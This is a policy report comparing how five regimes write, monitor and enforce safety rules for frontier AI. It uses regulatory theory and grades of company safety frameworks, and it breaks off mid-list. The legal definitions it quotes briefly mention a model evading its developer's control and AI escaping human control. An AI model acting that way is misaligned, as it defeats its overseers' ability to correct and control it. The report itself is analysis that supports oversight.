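# Who writes, monitors and enforces safety rules for frontier AI: five regimes compared

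## The three jobs and the five regimes

Safety rules for the most capable AI models involve three jobs, which are writing the rules, monitoring whether companies follow them, and enforcing them. A body that does one of these jobs may have no part in the others. Restaurant hygiene is often divided this way, with a legislature writing the rules, a local authority inspector checking whether staff follow them, and a court able to order the restaurant to close if they do not. The five regimes compared here divide the jobs differently: the voluntary practice of AI companies before 2025, testing by a government institute in the United Kingdom, the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, and state laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act).

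The first job, rule-writing, is deciding what a developer must do, including the thresholds at which duties begin and the safeguards tied to them. The second, monitoring, is gathering information that shows whether the developer follows the rules. The third, enforcement, is making a developer comply or face consequences, through a penalty, a court order, removal of the product from the market or public pressure.

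Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin set out this division in *The Government of Risk* (2001), an academic book about why governments regulate different risks differently. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) lists their three components as standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification. In *Non-Judicial Enforcement of Transnational Private Regulation*, the legal scholar Colin Scott treats norms, monitoring and behaviour modification as the conventional way to describe any regulatory regime.

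The underlying idea is a control system, such as a thermostat. It has a target temperature, a thermometer that measures the room, and a switch that turns on the heating when the reading falls too low. If any one of these fails, the other two are of little use. Scott's *Regulation in the Age of Governance* applies the same scheme to government and describes who usually does each job. In most OECD countries, legislatures make the rules, while government departments, specialist agencies and non-state bodies share the monitoring. Only courts can apply formal sanctions, once a monitor or a third party brings a case. The United States is unusual in how often it gives all three jobs to a single agency.

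Two of Scott's qualifications matter for AI. Private parties as well as courts can enforce rules, since customers and investors may punish a company by taking their business or money elsewhere. And regimes often work differently in practice than on paper, because monitoring is incomplete, companies and regulators read the same rule differently, or an agency prefers negotiation to sanctions. Knowing which body holds a power is therefore not enough to understand how a regime works.

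### Models, developers and harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually identify such models by the amount of computing used in training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of California's statute, sets two conditions. The model must be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Its training must also have used more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need over 3,000 years to reach that number, so developers run many thousands of chips at once.

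The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change. Later training can therefore push a model over the threshold even if the first run stayed below it, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California and New York impose some duties on every frontier developer and others, such as publishing a safety framework, only on large ones.

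A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a developer might commit to adding extra safeguards before it releases a model whose skill in biology exceeds a set level. Both state laws use the term "frontier AI framework".

The harms at issue are large ones. California and New York share a definition of "catastrophic risk" that combines a size of harm with a kind of conduct. A frontier model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

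- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

To meet the statute's definition, a risk must involve both harm of the required size and one of the three kinds of conduct. Some summaries miss this, including the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an otherwise useful explainer, which lists the casualty and damage figures beside the kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough. The definition excludes the risk of an autonomous cyberattack that would cost its victims $10 million and injure nobody. It also excludes risks from information that a person could find in much the same form elsewhere and from lawful activity of the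 federal government.

The EU uses a broader concept, "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists among these risks large-scale harm from cyberattacks, from AI that escapes human control, and from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents. It also lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, neither of which has a counterpart in the American definition. A recital to the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, adds major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors. The EU sets no minimum number of casualties for any of these.

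### The five regimes

**The voluntary period.** Before 2025, no safety duties for frontier developers applied in the EU, California or New York. Companies decided for themselves whether to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which was close to pure self-regulation. California's legislature later found that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding. Legislatures write findings to justify their statutes, so neither is a neutral history, but both legislatures credited the companies with the practice and objected mainly to its unevenness.

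**UK testing.** The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in early 2025. It has tested frontier models since its founding, so this regime overlaps the voluntary period. The regime is distinct because government staff do the monitoring. They examine models that the companies would otherwise have checked themselves or had checked by evaluators they chose. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) records that the institute has evaluated models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, both before and after release.

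As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It depends on the goodwill of developers. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap.

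**The EU AI Act and its code of practice.** The AI Act is binding law throughout the EU, but its duties take effect in stages. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the first year of those rules, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could talk to companies about compliance but could not enforce it. Its formal powers began on 2 August 2026, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A recent amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems but did not change these dates.

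The Act covers every provider (the EU's word for a developer) that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and imposes extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. The code of practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Companies that sign and follow it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act.

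**California's SB 53.** Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, have safety protocols in place before training began, and undergo an independent audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing. An expert group then recommended what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes as a bargain, in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and public bodies gain the means to check their claims.

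The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It is a binding state statute and the first in the United States on frontier AI safety. American law usually gives all three jobs to one agency, but under SB 53 the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' reports and the attorney general brings cases. The text sets no territorial limit, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

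**New York's RAISE Act.** The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended, final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. As of December 2026, the Act does not yet bind anyone because it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

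Many summaries from 2025 describe wording that has since been removed. As Cooley explains, the original Act prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", required annual independent audits and identified large developers by how much they spent on computing. The amendment removed all of this and replaced it with much of California's text. New York kept or added a few provisions of its own, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement with the state.

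The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers a frontier model if any part of its development, deployment or operation takes place in New York. It exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the regime. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that the office made that hire in September 2026. By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

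Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, though it is not one of the five regimes compared here. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Thresholds

Only three of the five regimes have legal thresholds. In the voluntary period each company decided whether to take part, and UK AISI tests the models that developers agree to share.

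| Regime | Training computation | Annual revenue | Effect of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Computation makes the model a frontier model; revenue makes its developer a large frontier developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No revenue test | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |

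The EU's training-compute threshold is ten times lower, so a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train falls into the EU's strictest category for general-purpose models but is not a frontier model in California or New York. In those two states, a small company is also exempt from the duties reserved for large developers, even if its model is very large, while in the EU a company's revenue does not affect how its model is classified.

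The EU's threshold is also less rigid than the American one. A provider may contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes. The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress, such as more efficient algorithms or hardware, makes this necessary.

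California has no such shortcut. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training starts that the law will apply to it. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. New York's new office may write rules to implement the RAISE Act and, from 2028, will recommend updates to it in an annual report.

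## Types of arrangement from self-regulation to government regulation

Many arrangements lie between a company that regulates itself and a state that writes, monitors and enforces the rules. Since the 1980s, scholars have classified them under names such as self-regulation, co-regulation and meta-regulation. These names overlap because some scholars classify by how closely government is involved, others by who takes part, and others by the stage of regulation.

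*Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the economic literature, classifies arrangements on two scales. The first measures independence from government. At one end a firm or group makes its rules privately, and at the other a minister or public authority approves them. In between, representatives of the public take part in the decision without having the final say. The second scale measures legal force, and runs from voluntary standards, through norms that a group enforces by shunning offenders, to rules that bind in law. An arrangement's place on one scale does not determine its place on the other. For example, a trade association may write its rules without help from government and still bind its members to them by contract.

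According to Ogus, lawyers usually treat self-regulation as delegated law-making, in which the state gives some of its power to a body made up mainly of the people or firms being regulated, as many countries do with doctors and lawyers. Economists analyse this much as they would analyse hiring a specialist. The legislature decides that an activity needs rules and then considers who could write, monitor and enforce them most cheaply. The risk, as usual with specialists, is that the body knows more than the legislature and may serve its own interests.

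### Degrees of government involvement

Black (2001) compared official definitions of self-regulation in *Decentring Regulation* and found that they contradict one another. Many governments used the term only for rules that an industry writes and enforces with little or no official involvement. In Canada it meant the state's delegation of power to the professions, so there was "nothing voluntary about self regulation", according to a government guide. Britain's National Consumer Council extended it to eight kinds of code, some with legal force, because industry had helped draft them. Some writers use the term for an industry governing its members, and others for one firm's internal controls.

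Black's own typology dates from an earlier article, *Constitutionalising Self-Regulation* (1996). It covers self-regulation by groups and sorts it by the group's relationship with government:

- **Voluntary:** government plays no part, direct or indirect.
- **Coerced:** the industry writes and imposes rules because government threatens to legislate if it does not.
- **Sanctioned:** the group writes the rules and government approves them. ("Sanctioned" here means approved, not punished.)
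- **Mandated:** government requires or designates a group to write and enforce rules within a framework that government sets.

These categories differ more in where the rules come from than in who checks compliance, so Black mentions some further variants. In "verified" self-regulation, third parties such as auditors or campaign groups monitor compliance. In "accredited" self-regulation, another non-governmental body, such as a standards council, vouches for the rules and for compliance with them.

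### Enforced self-regulation

The criminologist John Braithwaite wanted a middle way between detailed government rules, which he considered slow, costly and bad for innovation, and trust in companies, which he considered naive. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a model that works as follows:

1. The government compels each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances.
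2. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment. It may not approve anything below the minimum standards that the legislature has set.
3. The company sets up an independent compliance group, which does most of the inspecting. Government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough, partly by looking at how many offenders the company has disciplined.
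4. If managers overrule the compliance group, its director must tell the agency. A director who fails to do so commits a crime.
5. The state can punish a company for breaking its own approved rules.

Companies too small to afford a compliance group would still get ordinary government inspections.

Braithwaite's main illustration is accounting. Most countries required companies to produce "true and fair" accounts, but prosecutors struggled to prove a breach because a company could always find an expert to defend its methods. A single detailed rulebook could not suit both a bank and a manufacturer. Under his model, each company would write its own specific accounting rules, the agency would ratify them and investors could read them. A prosecutor would then only need to show that the company had broken its own rules.

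Braithwaite also gives an economic argument, taken from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, for letting rules differ between companies. A company compares the cost of complying with the expected cost of not complying, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the expected cost of breaking a standard is $3 million, a company with a new plant that can comply for $1 million will do so, but one with an old plant that would have to spend $5 million will not. If the old plant instead faced a laxer rule that cost $2 million to meet, both companies would comply and total harm could fall. Tightening a uniform standard beyond a certain point can therefore worsen overall performance.

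Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, revised the model and explained that self-regulation is "enforced" in two senses. The state requires the company to regulate itself, and it can also enforce the rules the company writes. They added that a government can delegate rule-writing, monitoring and punishment separately, so a company that drafts its own rules need not also judge its own breaches. In a variant, the agency publishes default rules and lets each company either follow them or propose its own. If the defaults are strict, most companies have a reason to propose their own rules, and they must justify any departure from the defaults.

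The model's main drawback is the work it creates for the agency, which has to negotiate with companies one by one. Ogus concludes that it makes sense only where the companies are large and the activity requires substantially different standards. Frontier AI, with its few large developers, comes closer to meeting the first condition than most industries do.

### Co-regulation and meta-regulation

In co-regulation, the state and private parties share a regulatory task. Ayres and Braithwaite use the term for rules that an industry association writes under government oversight and that apply to the whole industry rather than one company. Their example is a code for supermarket checkout scanners in Australia, which retailers negotiated with the national trade regulator and consumer groups. Customers who caught a scanner charging the wrong price got the item free, so they did much of the enforcement.

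In 2003 the EU's institutions adopted more formal definitions, which *Quis custodiet ipsos custodies in the Internet* (Cave and Marsden, 2008) reproduces. In co-regulation, a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts recognised private parties with achieving them. In self-regulation, such parties adopt common guidelines among themselves. The institutions agreed to use neither where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. According to Ogus, co-regulation also has a practical weakness, because the industry body knows more than the agency that supervises it and may withhold information unless it expects the result to favour its members.

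Meta-regulation gives companies more discretion. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) places meta-regulation and self-regulation between complete freedom for business and government rules backed by sanctions, in effect sorting approaches by how much discretion a company keeps. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) defines meta-regulation as deliberate efforts to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations. A food regulator might, for example, require every manufacturer to identify the hazards in its own factory and write a plan to control them. Officials then look at how the company manages its risks and do not prescribe a cooking temperature. Unlike Braithwaite's model, this approach does not depend on an agency approving each plan or penalizing each departure from it.

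Whether meta-regulation works depends heavily on the regulator. *It runs in the family* (2010), an article in *Regulation and Governance* comparing meta-regulation with related approaches, argues that it is likely to have many advantages where regulators are uncertain what to require or where non-compliance is entrenched. But the article also argues that achieving these advantages takes a rare combination of a highly capable regulator, a stable agenda and political support. An agency that adopts meta-regulation because it lacks expertise may therefore be unable to make it work.

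### Sorting by participant and by stage

Other typologies classify arrangements by who takes part. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal drew a "governance triangle" with the state, firms and civil society (groups such as charities, campaigners and consumer organisations) at its corners, and placed each scheme by how much each group contributes. The triangle separates an industry's code from a forest certification scheme that environmental groups helped to create, although both are private. Steurer (2013), in *Disentangling governance*, points out that Abbott and Snidal covered only formal international standard-setting and deliberately left out looser forms of influence, such as pressure from campaigners. Four of the seven types in his own typology involve government. The other three are regulation by business alone, by civil society alone, and by the two together.

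Porter and Ronit (2006), in *Self-Regulation as Policy Process*, divide private rule-making into five stages: agenda-setting, problem identification, decision, implementation and evaluation. They find that self-regulation is rarely completely separate from public authority, which tends to support it at one stage or another. For example, a code that an industry drafted alone may look voluntary, even though the industry wrote it because a minister raised the problem and later relies on a court to uphold it.

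### FINRA and the SEC

The label "self-regulation" can be misleading, as American brokerage regulation shows. Federal law classes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body, as a "self-regulatory organization". But brokers who deal with the public must generally join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

FINRA needs the federal government's permission to do its work. When a body like FINRA applies for registration, the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires the SEC to publish the application and let interested people comment. A related provision, *Registered securities associations*, forbids registration unless the SEC finds that the association has the capacity to enforce compliance.

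**Rule-writing.** FINRA drafts rules on how its members must behave, such as what a broker must find out about a customer before recommending an investment. The U.S. Code (2010) requires a self-regulatory organization like FINRA to file every rule it proposes to add, change or delete with the SEC. The SEC approves or rejects the more important proposals and can amend FINRA's rules itself. Brokers must also follow rules set by Congress and the SEC.

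**Monitoring.** FINRA inspects its member firms, and the SEC can inspect both the firms and FINRA. Historically, the private body has inspected a larger share of firms. Braithwaite reports that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the SEC inspected only 5.5 percent of dealers outside the association in 1969. The figures cover different years and different groups of firms, and they don't measure how thorough the inspections were. Still, the gap is large enough to explain why the government wanted the association's help.

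**Enforcement.** FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can ask the SEC to review the decision and then go to a federal appeals court. The SEC can also bring its own cases against brokers, whether or not FINRA acts.

A brokerage firm therefore has little choice about this. Some trading firms have avoided membership through an exemption for members of a stock exchange, but the SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* set out to narrow it, partly because of the growth of firms that trade electronically with their own money, particularly in US government bonds.

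The term for this arrangement in American law is self-regulation. In Black's scheme it is sanctioned self-regulation, because the SEC approves the rules, but it is also close to mandated self-regulation, because a statute provides for the body that writes them. Under the EU's 2003 definition it would look like co-regulation. All of these descriptions are defensible, but none specifies who can inspect a broker's books or put it out of business.

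### The duty to have a rule and the choice of what it says

Writing the rules means deciding whether a company must have a rule at all and what the rule says. Different bodies can make these two decisions.

The state may decide whether a rule is mandatory, what it requires, both, or neither. A law may require every employer to have an evacuation plan but let the employer choose the routes and the frequency of drills. No farmer in the United States has to sell organic produce, but a farmer who uses the label must meet the federal government's definition. With a speed limit, the state makes both decisions. When a company voluntarily adopts its own ethics code, the company makes both.

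Laws also vary in how far they dictate a plan's content. A law can list the topics a plan must cover without setting a required level of safety. For example, an evacuation plan might have to discuss exits but still be lawful if it provides too few. To address this, Braithwaite's model lets the agency reject weak drafts and sets minimum standards in legislation. For coal mining, he suggested that the law could direct the agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a set year.

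If a company's own safety rules need no approval and don't have to meet a minimum standard, penalties for breaking them can give the company a reason to write vaguely and promise little. Detailed, demanding commitments would expose it to a greater risk of punishment.

### Two questions to ask about each job

Two questions are a more reliable guide than an arrangement's name to where it falls between self-regulation and government regulation. The first is who does each job: the company, an independent outsider or the state. The second is whether the company may lawfully decline. Rule-writing involves two decisions, whether to impose a duty and what the rules say, so the questions apply to each separately.

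An independent outsider is a person or body that belongs to neither the state nor the company. An auditor that the company chooses and pays counts as one, though less clearly than an auditor that someone else appoints. An industry association is an intermediate case because it is separate from each member firm, but the firms together may control it.

| | Voluntary company code | Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation | FINRA and the SEC |
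|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have rules | Company takes it on | State imposes it | State imposes it |
| Content of the rules | Company | Company drafts, agency approves | FINRA drafts, SEC approves or amends |
| Monitoring | Company | Company's compliance group, which the agency audits | FINRA and the SEC |
| Enforcement | Company | Company disciplines staff, state punishes breaches | FINRA and the SEC, with appeal to the courts |
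| May a firm lawfully decline? | Yes, every job | No | No, if it deals with the public |

In these three cases the answer to the second question is the same for every job, but it can differ from one job to another. For example, a law might require a company to publish a safety plan but let it refuse outside inspectors.

"Lawfully" is a deliberately narrow test, and some companies that are legally free to decline cannot realistically do so. Scott describes how supermarket chains require suppliers to meet private standards, and a small supplier that depends on one or two chains has few alternatives. Black's coerced self-regulation raises a similar difficulty, since an industry under threat of legislation is still legally free to refuse. The distinction still matters because a government can drop a threat overnight or lose the votes to carry it out, whereas a legal duty binds until it is repealed.

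### The case for self-regulation and the case against it

Supporters of self-regulation usually argue first that companies know their own products and can find problems that a visiting official would miss. Braithwaite visited an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company where inspectors from headquarters came twice a year without warning, usually three at a time, and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors can also use methods that officials cannot. A quality manager who suspected that his laboratory was recording weak samples as full strength slipped in some understrength product to see whether anyone would report it.

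These examples come from interviews and visits in the drug industry, and Braithwaite says its more reputable companies have the strongest inspection teams. The examples show what a company can do when it wants to, but as he says, companies that are more capable of regulating themselves are not necessarily more willing. Voluntary programmes stop violations that cost the company money or make no difference to its profits, and a few that bring short-term gains. Companies commonly ignore recommendations that would cost them more than those short-term gains.

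Self-regulation can also be quicker. When researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer, a general rule may take years, because every industry that uses the chemical has its own objections to the draft. Under Braithwaite's model, all companies would have to write stricter rules immediately, and the willing ones would already be following theirs while the agency argued with the rest. But companies could loosen their rules just as quickly, unless an outsider had to approve the change. Braithwaite accepts that some new methods will be worse than the old ones, and he relies on vigilant regulators and lawsuits by victims to limit the damage.

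Governments also cannot afford to inspect everything, even where the danger is great. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a 1989 estimate that American officials monitored only 1 or 2 percent of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. Self-regulation shifts the cost of monitoring from taxpayers to the industry. Braithwaite considers this fair because the price of a product then includes the cost of controlling its harms. But shifting the cost does not reduce it, and Ayres and Braithwaite, who call compulsory self-regulation a hidden tax, warn that a government short of money may choose it even where public inspection would be cheaper.

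The main argument against self-regulation is that an industry that writes its own rules can favour itself without having to lobby a regulator. Defenders reply that when customers cannot judge quality before they buy, one firm's bad work hurts the other firms' reputation and sales, so the group has a reason to discipline it. Ogus reports a prediction that this will work where monitoring is cheap, local markets are few and customers can easily switch suppliers. Customers must also notice the bad work, which is less likely when the harm is rare or falls on somebody else.

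Weak sanctions are another common complaint. Research that Ogus surveys on advertising and commodity exchanges found that industry bodies became aggressive only when they saw a threat of government intervention. Scott argues that discipline depends on how much members need to belong. A body that needs its members more than they need it will treat them gently, but the threat of expulsion is usually enough to discipline a firm that cannot trade without membership. Private discipline is strong among diamond dealers. If a trader does not promptly obey an arbitration decision, diamond exchanges around the world may display the decision with the trader's photograph.

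Economists worry most about barriers to entry. A profession that issues its own licences can keep newcomers out and charge more. Studies that allowed for differences such as length of training found strong evidence of excess earnings among opticians, dry cleaners, lawyers and dentists. Results for architects and other medical professions were less conclusive, according to Ogus. He suggests letting several self-regulatory bodies compete, so that one with needless restrictions would lose business to the others. For this to work, customers must be able to tell the bodies' standards apart, and their purchases must not do significant harm to third parties. Otherwise the body with the laxest rules could attract both companies and customers while other people bore the risk.

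Frontier AI laws mainly address harm to third parties, since the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may never have used the model involved. Competition between private rulebooks does little to protect these people. The government guides that Black examined in Australia and Britain also suggested that self-regulation should not cover particularly high-risk activities.

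## Rules written by the companies, first by choice and then under state law

Companies wrote the first safety rules for frontier AI. They still write most of the rules' content, though California now requires such rules and New York soon will. Governments have mostly decided that a safety framework should exist and which subjects it should cover. Companies decide how capable a model must be before a safeguard applies, and what the safeguard is.

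### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced a common set of voluntary commitments it had negotiated with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to involve outside testers, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

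The White House commitments contained no capability thresholds. Companies promised to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the commitments did not specify how much help was too much or what a company should do if a model gave that much.

The companies first wrote their own safety rules by choice. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set stricter safeguards for each higher level. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI said it would release only models that rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. In May 2024 Google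 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels" for several dangers, though it did not firmly tie each level to particular safeguards. All three companies chose their own thresholds and kept the right to change both the thresholds and the documents.

Days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had signed. This time governments asked for the framework itself. Each company promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The companies would choose the thresholds with advice from outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but no government had to approve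 the result.

Most of the well-known developers kept the promise to publish a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists twelve that did: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others had made the commitment but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the commitment nor published a framework.

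### One rule from threshold to safeguard

A rule in a safety framework usually has an "if-then" form. If a model reaches a certain level of danger, the company must have safeguards of a certain strength. Stelling and colleagues call the measure of danger a "key risk indicator" (for example, a score on a test of biological knowledge) and the measure of the safeguard a "key control indicator" (for example, the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks). A complete rule needs a threshold for each indicator and a reason to believe that meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk acceptable.

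Anthropic's policy, for example, set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

That month Anthropic was preparing to release its model Claude Opus 4. Its staff and outside experts questioned the model about dangerous biology, ran automated tests, and held a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had been able to rule out that earlier models had crossed the threshold. It concluded that it could not do so for Claude Opus 4 and applied the Level 3 safeguards as a precaution.

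To prevent misuse, Anthropic ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones as they happen, and paid outsiders to look for ways around them. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it limited how much data could leave its systems and required a second person to approve certain kinds of access. The policy would have required a company without such safeguards to hold the model back.

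The rule led Anthropic to use classifiers, even though they cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate questions from scientists. But "significantly help" has no clear cut-off, and the policy let Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model had reached that point. Another company with the same rule could have decided that the increase in the same trial was not significant and released the model with weaker safeguards, without breaking the rule.

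### SaferAI's grading

Stelling and colleagues have graded the twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They took 65 criteria from a 2025 paper that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI. The criteria form four groups, which count equally towards the overall score.

| Group of criteria | What a framework should contain | Median score | Score from combining the best provisions |
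|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown dangers and to work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds for dangers and safeguards | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company discloses | 20% | 75% |

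A framework that did not mention a subject scored 0 percent on that criterion, one that covered it moderately well scored 50, and an exemplary one scored 100. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 for Anthropic, with a median of 18. OpenAI scored 33. Anthropic's 34, for example, is the average of its scores in the four groups, which were 26, 21, 41 and 49.

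The last column describes a hypothetical framework that combines the highest-scoring provision on each criterion from the twelve companies' frameworks. It would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. So when a company calls a commitment impractical, a competitor has often already made it. The gap is widest in governance, even though companies could copy arrangements that other industries have used for decades. Most frameworks did not provide for an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

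The rules themselves also had weaknesses. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe". The frameworks mostly covered a fixed list of dangers and had no process for finding new ones. Most companies also used phrases like "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development. This wording leaves room for judgement in a young field, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken its commitments.

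SaferAI graded companies' documents, not their conduct, against a deliberately ambitious benchmark, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that a company takes 18 percent of the precautions it should. A careful company would score badly if it published little, and a company that made detailed promises would score well even if it ignored them. Stelling and colleagues note, for instance, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing such results. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even one set too high to have any effect.

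The grading also involves judgement, though the researchers publish their reasons for all 780 scores. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, is the lead author of the paper that supplied the criteria, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Rankings based on other evidence can differ sharply. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent because it also considered matters such as safety research.

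The grades are best read as a measure of how well a framework lets outsiders predict and check a company's conduct. By that measure, the companies wrote themselves vague rules that were hard to hold them to. They did so before SB 53 took effect, so avoiding its penalties is unlikely to have been their main reason for being vague.

### California's framework duty

California turned the voluntary practice into a legal duty. Plural Policy's record of the bill's progress, *SB 53* (2025), shows that lawmakers amended it seven times before the Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate agreed to the final version by 29 to 8. The final text, in AGORA's copy, requires every large frontier developer to write, implement and comply with a framework, and to publish it prominently on its website.

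The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
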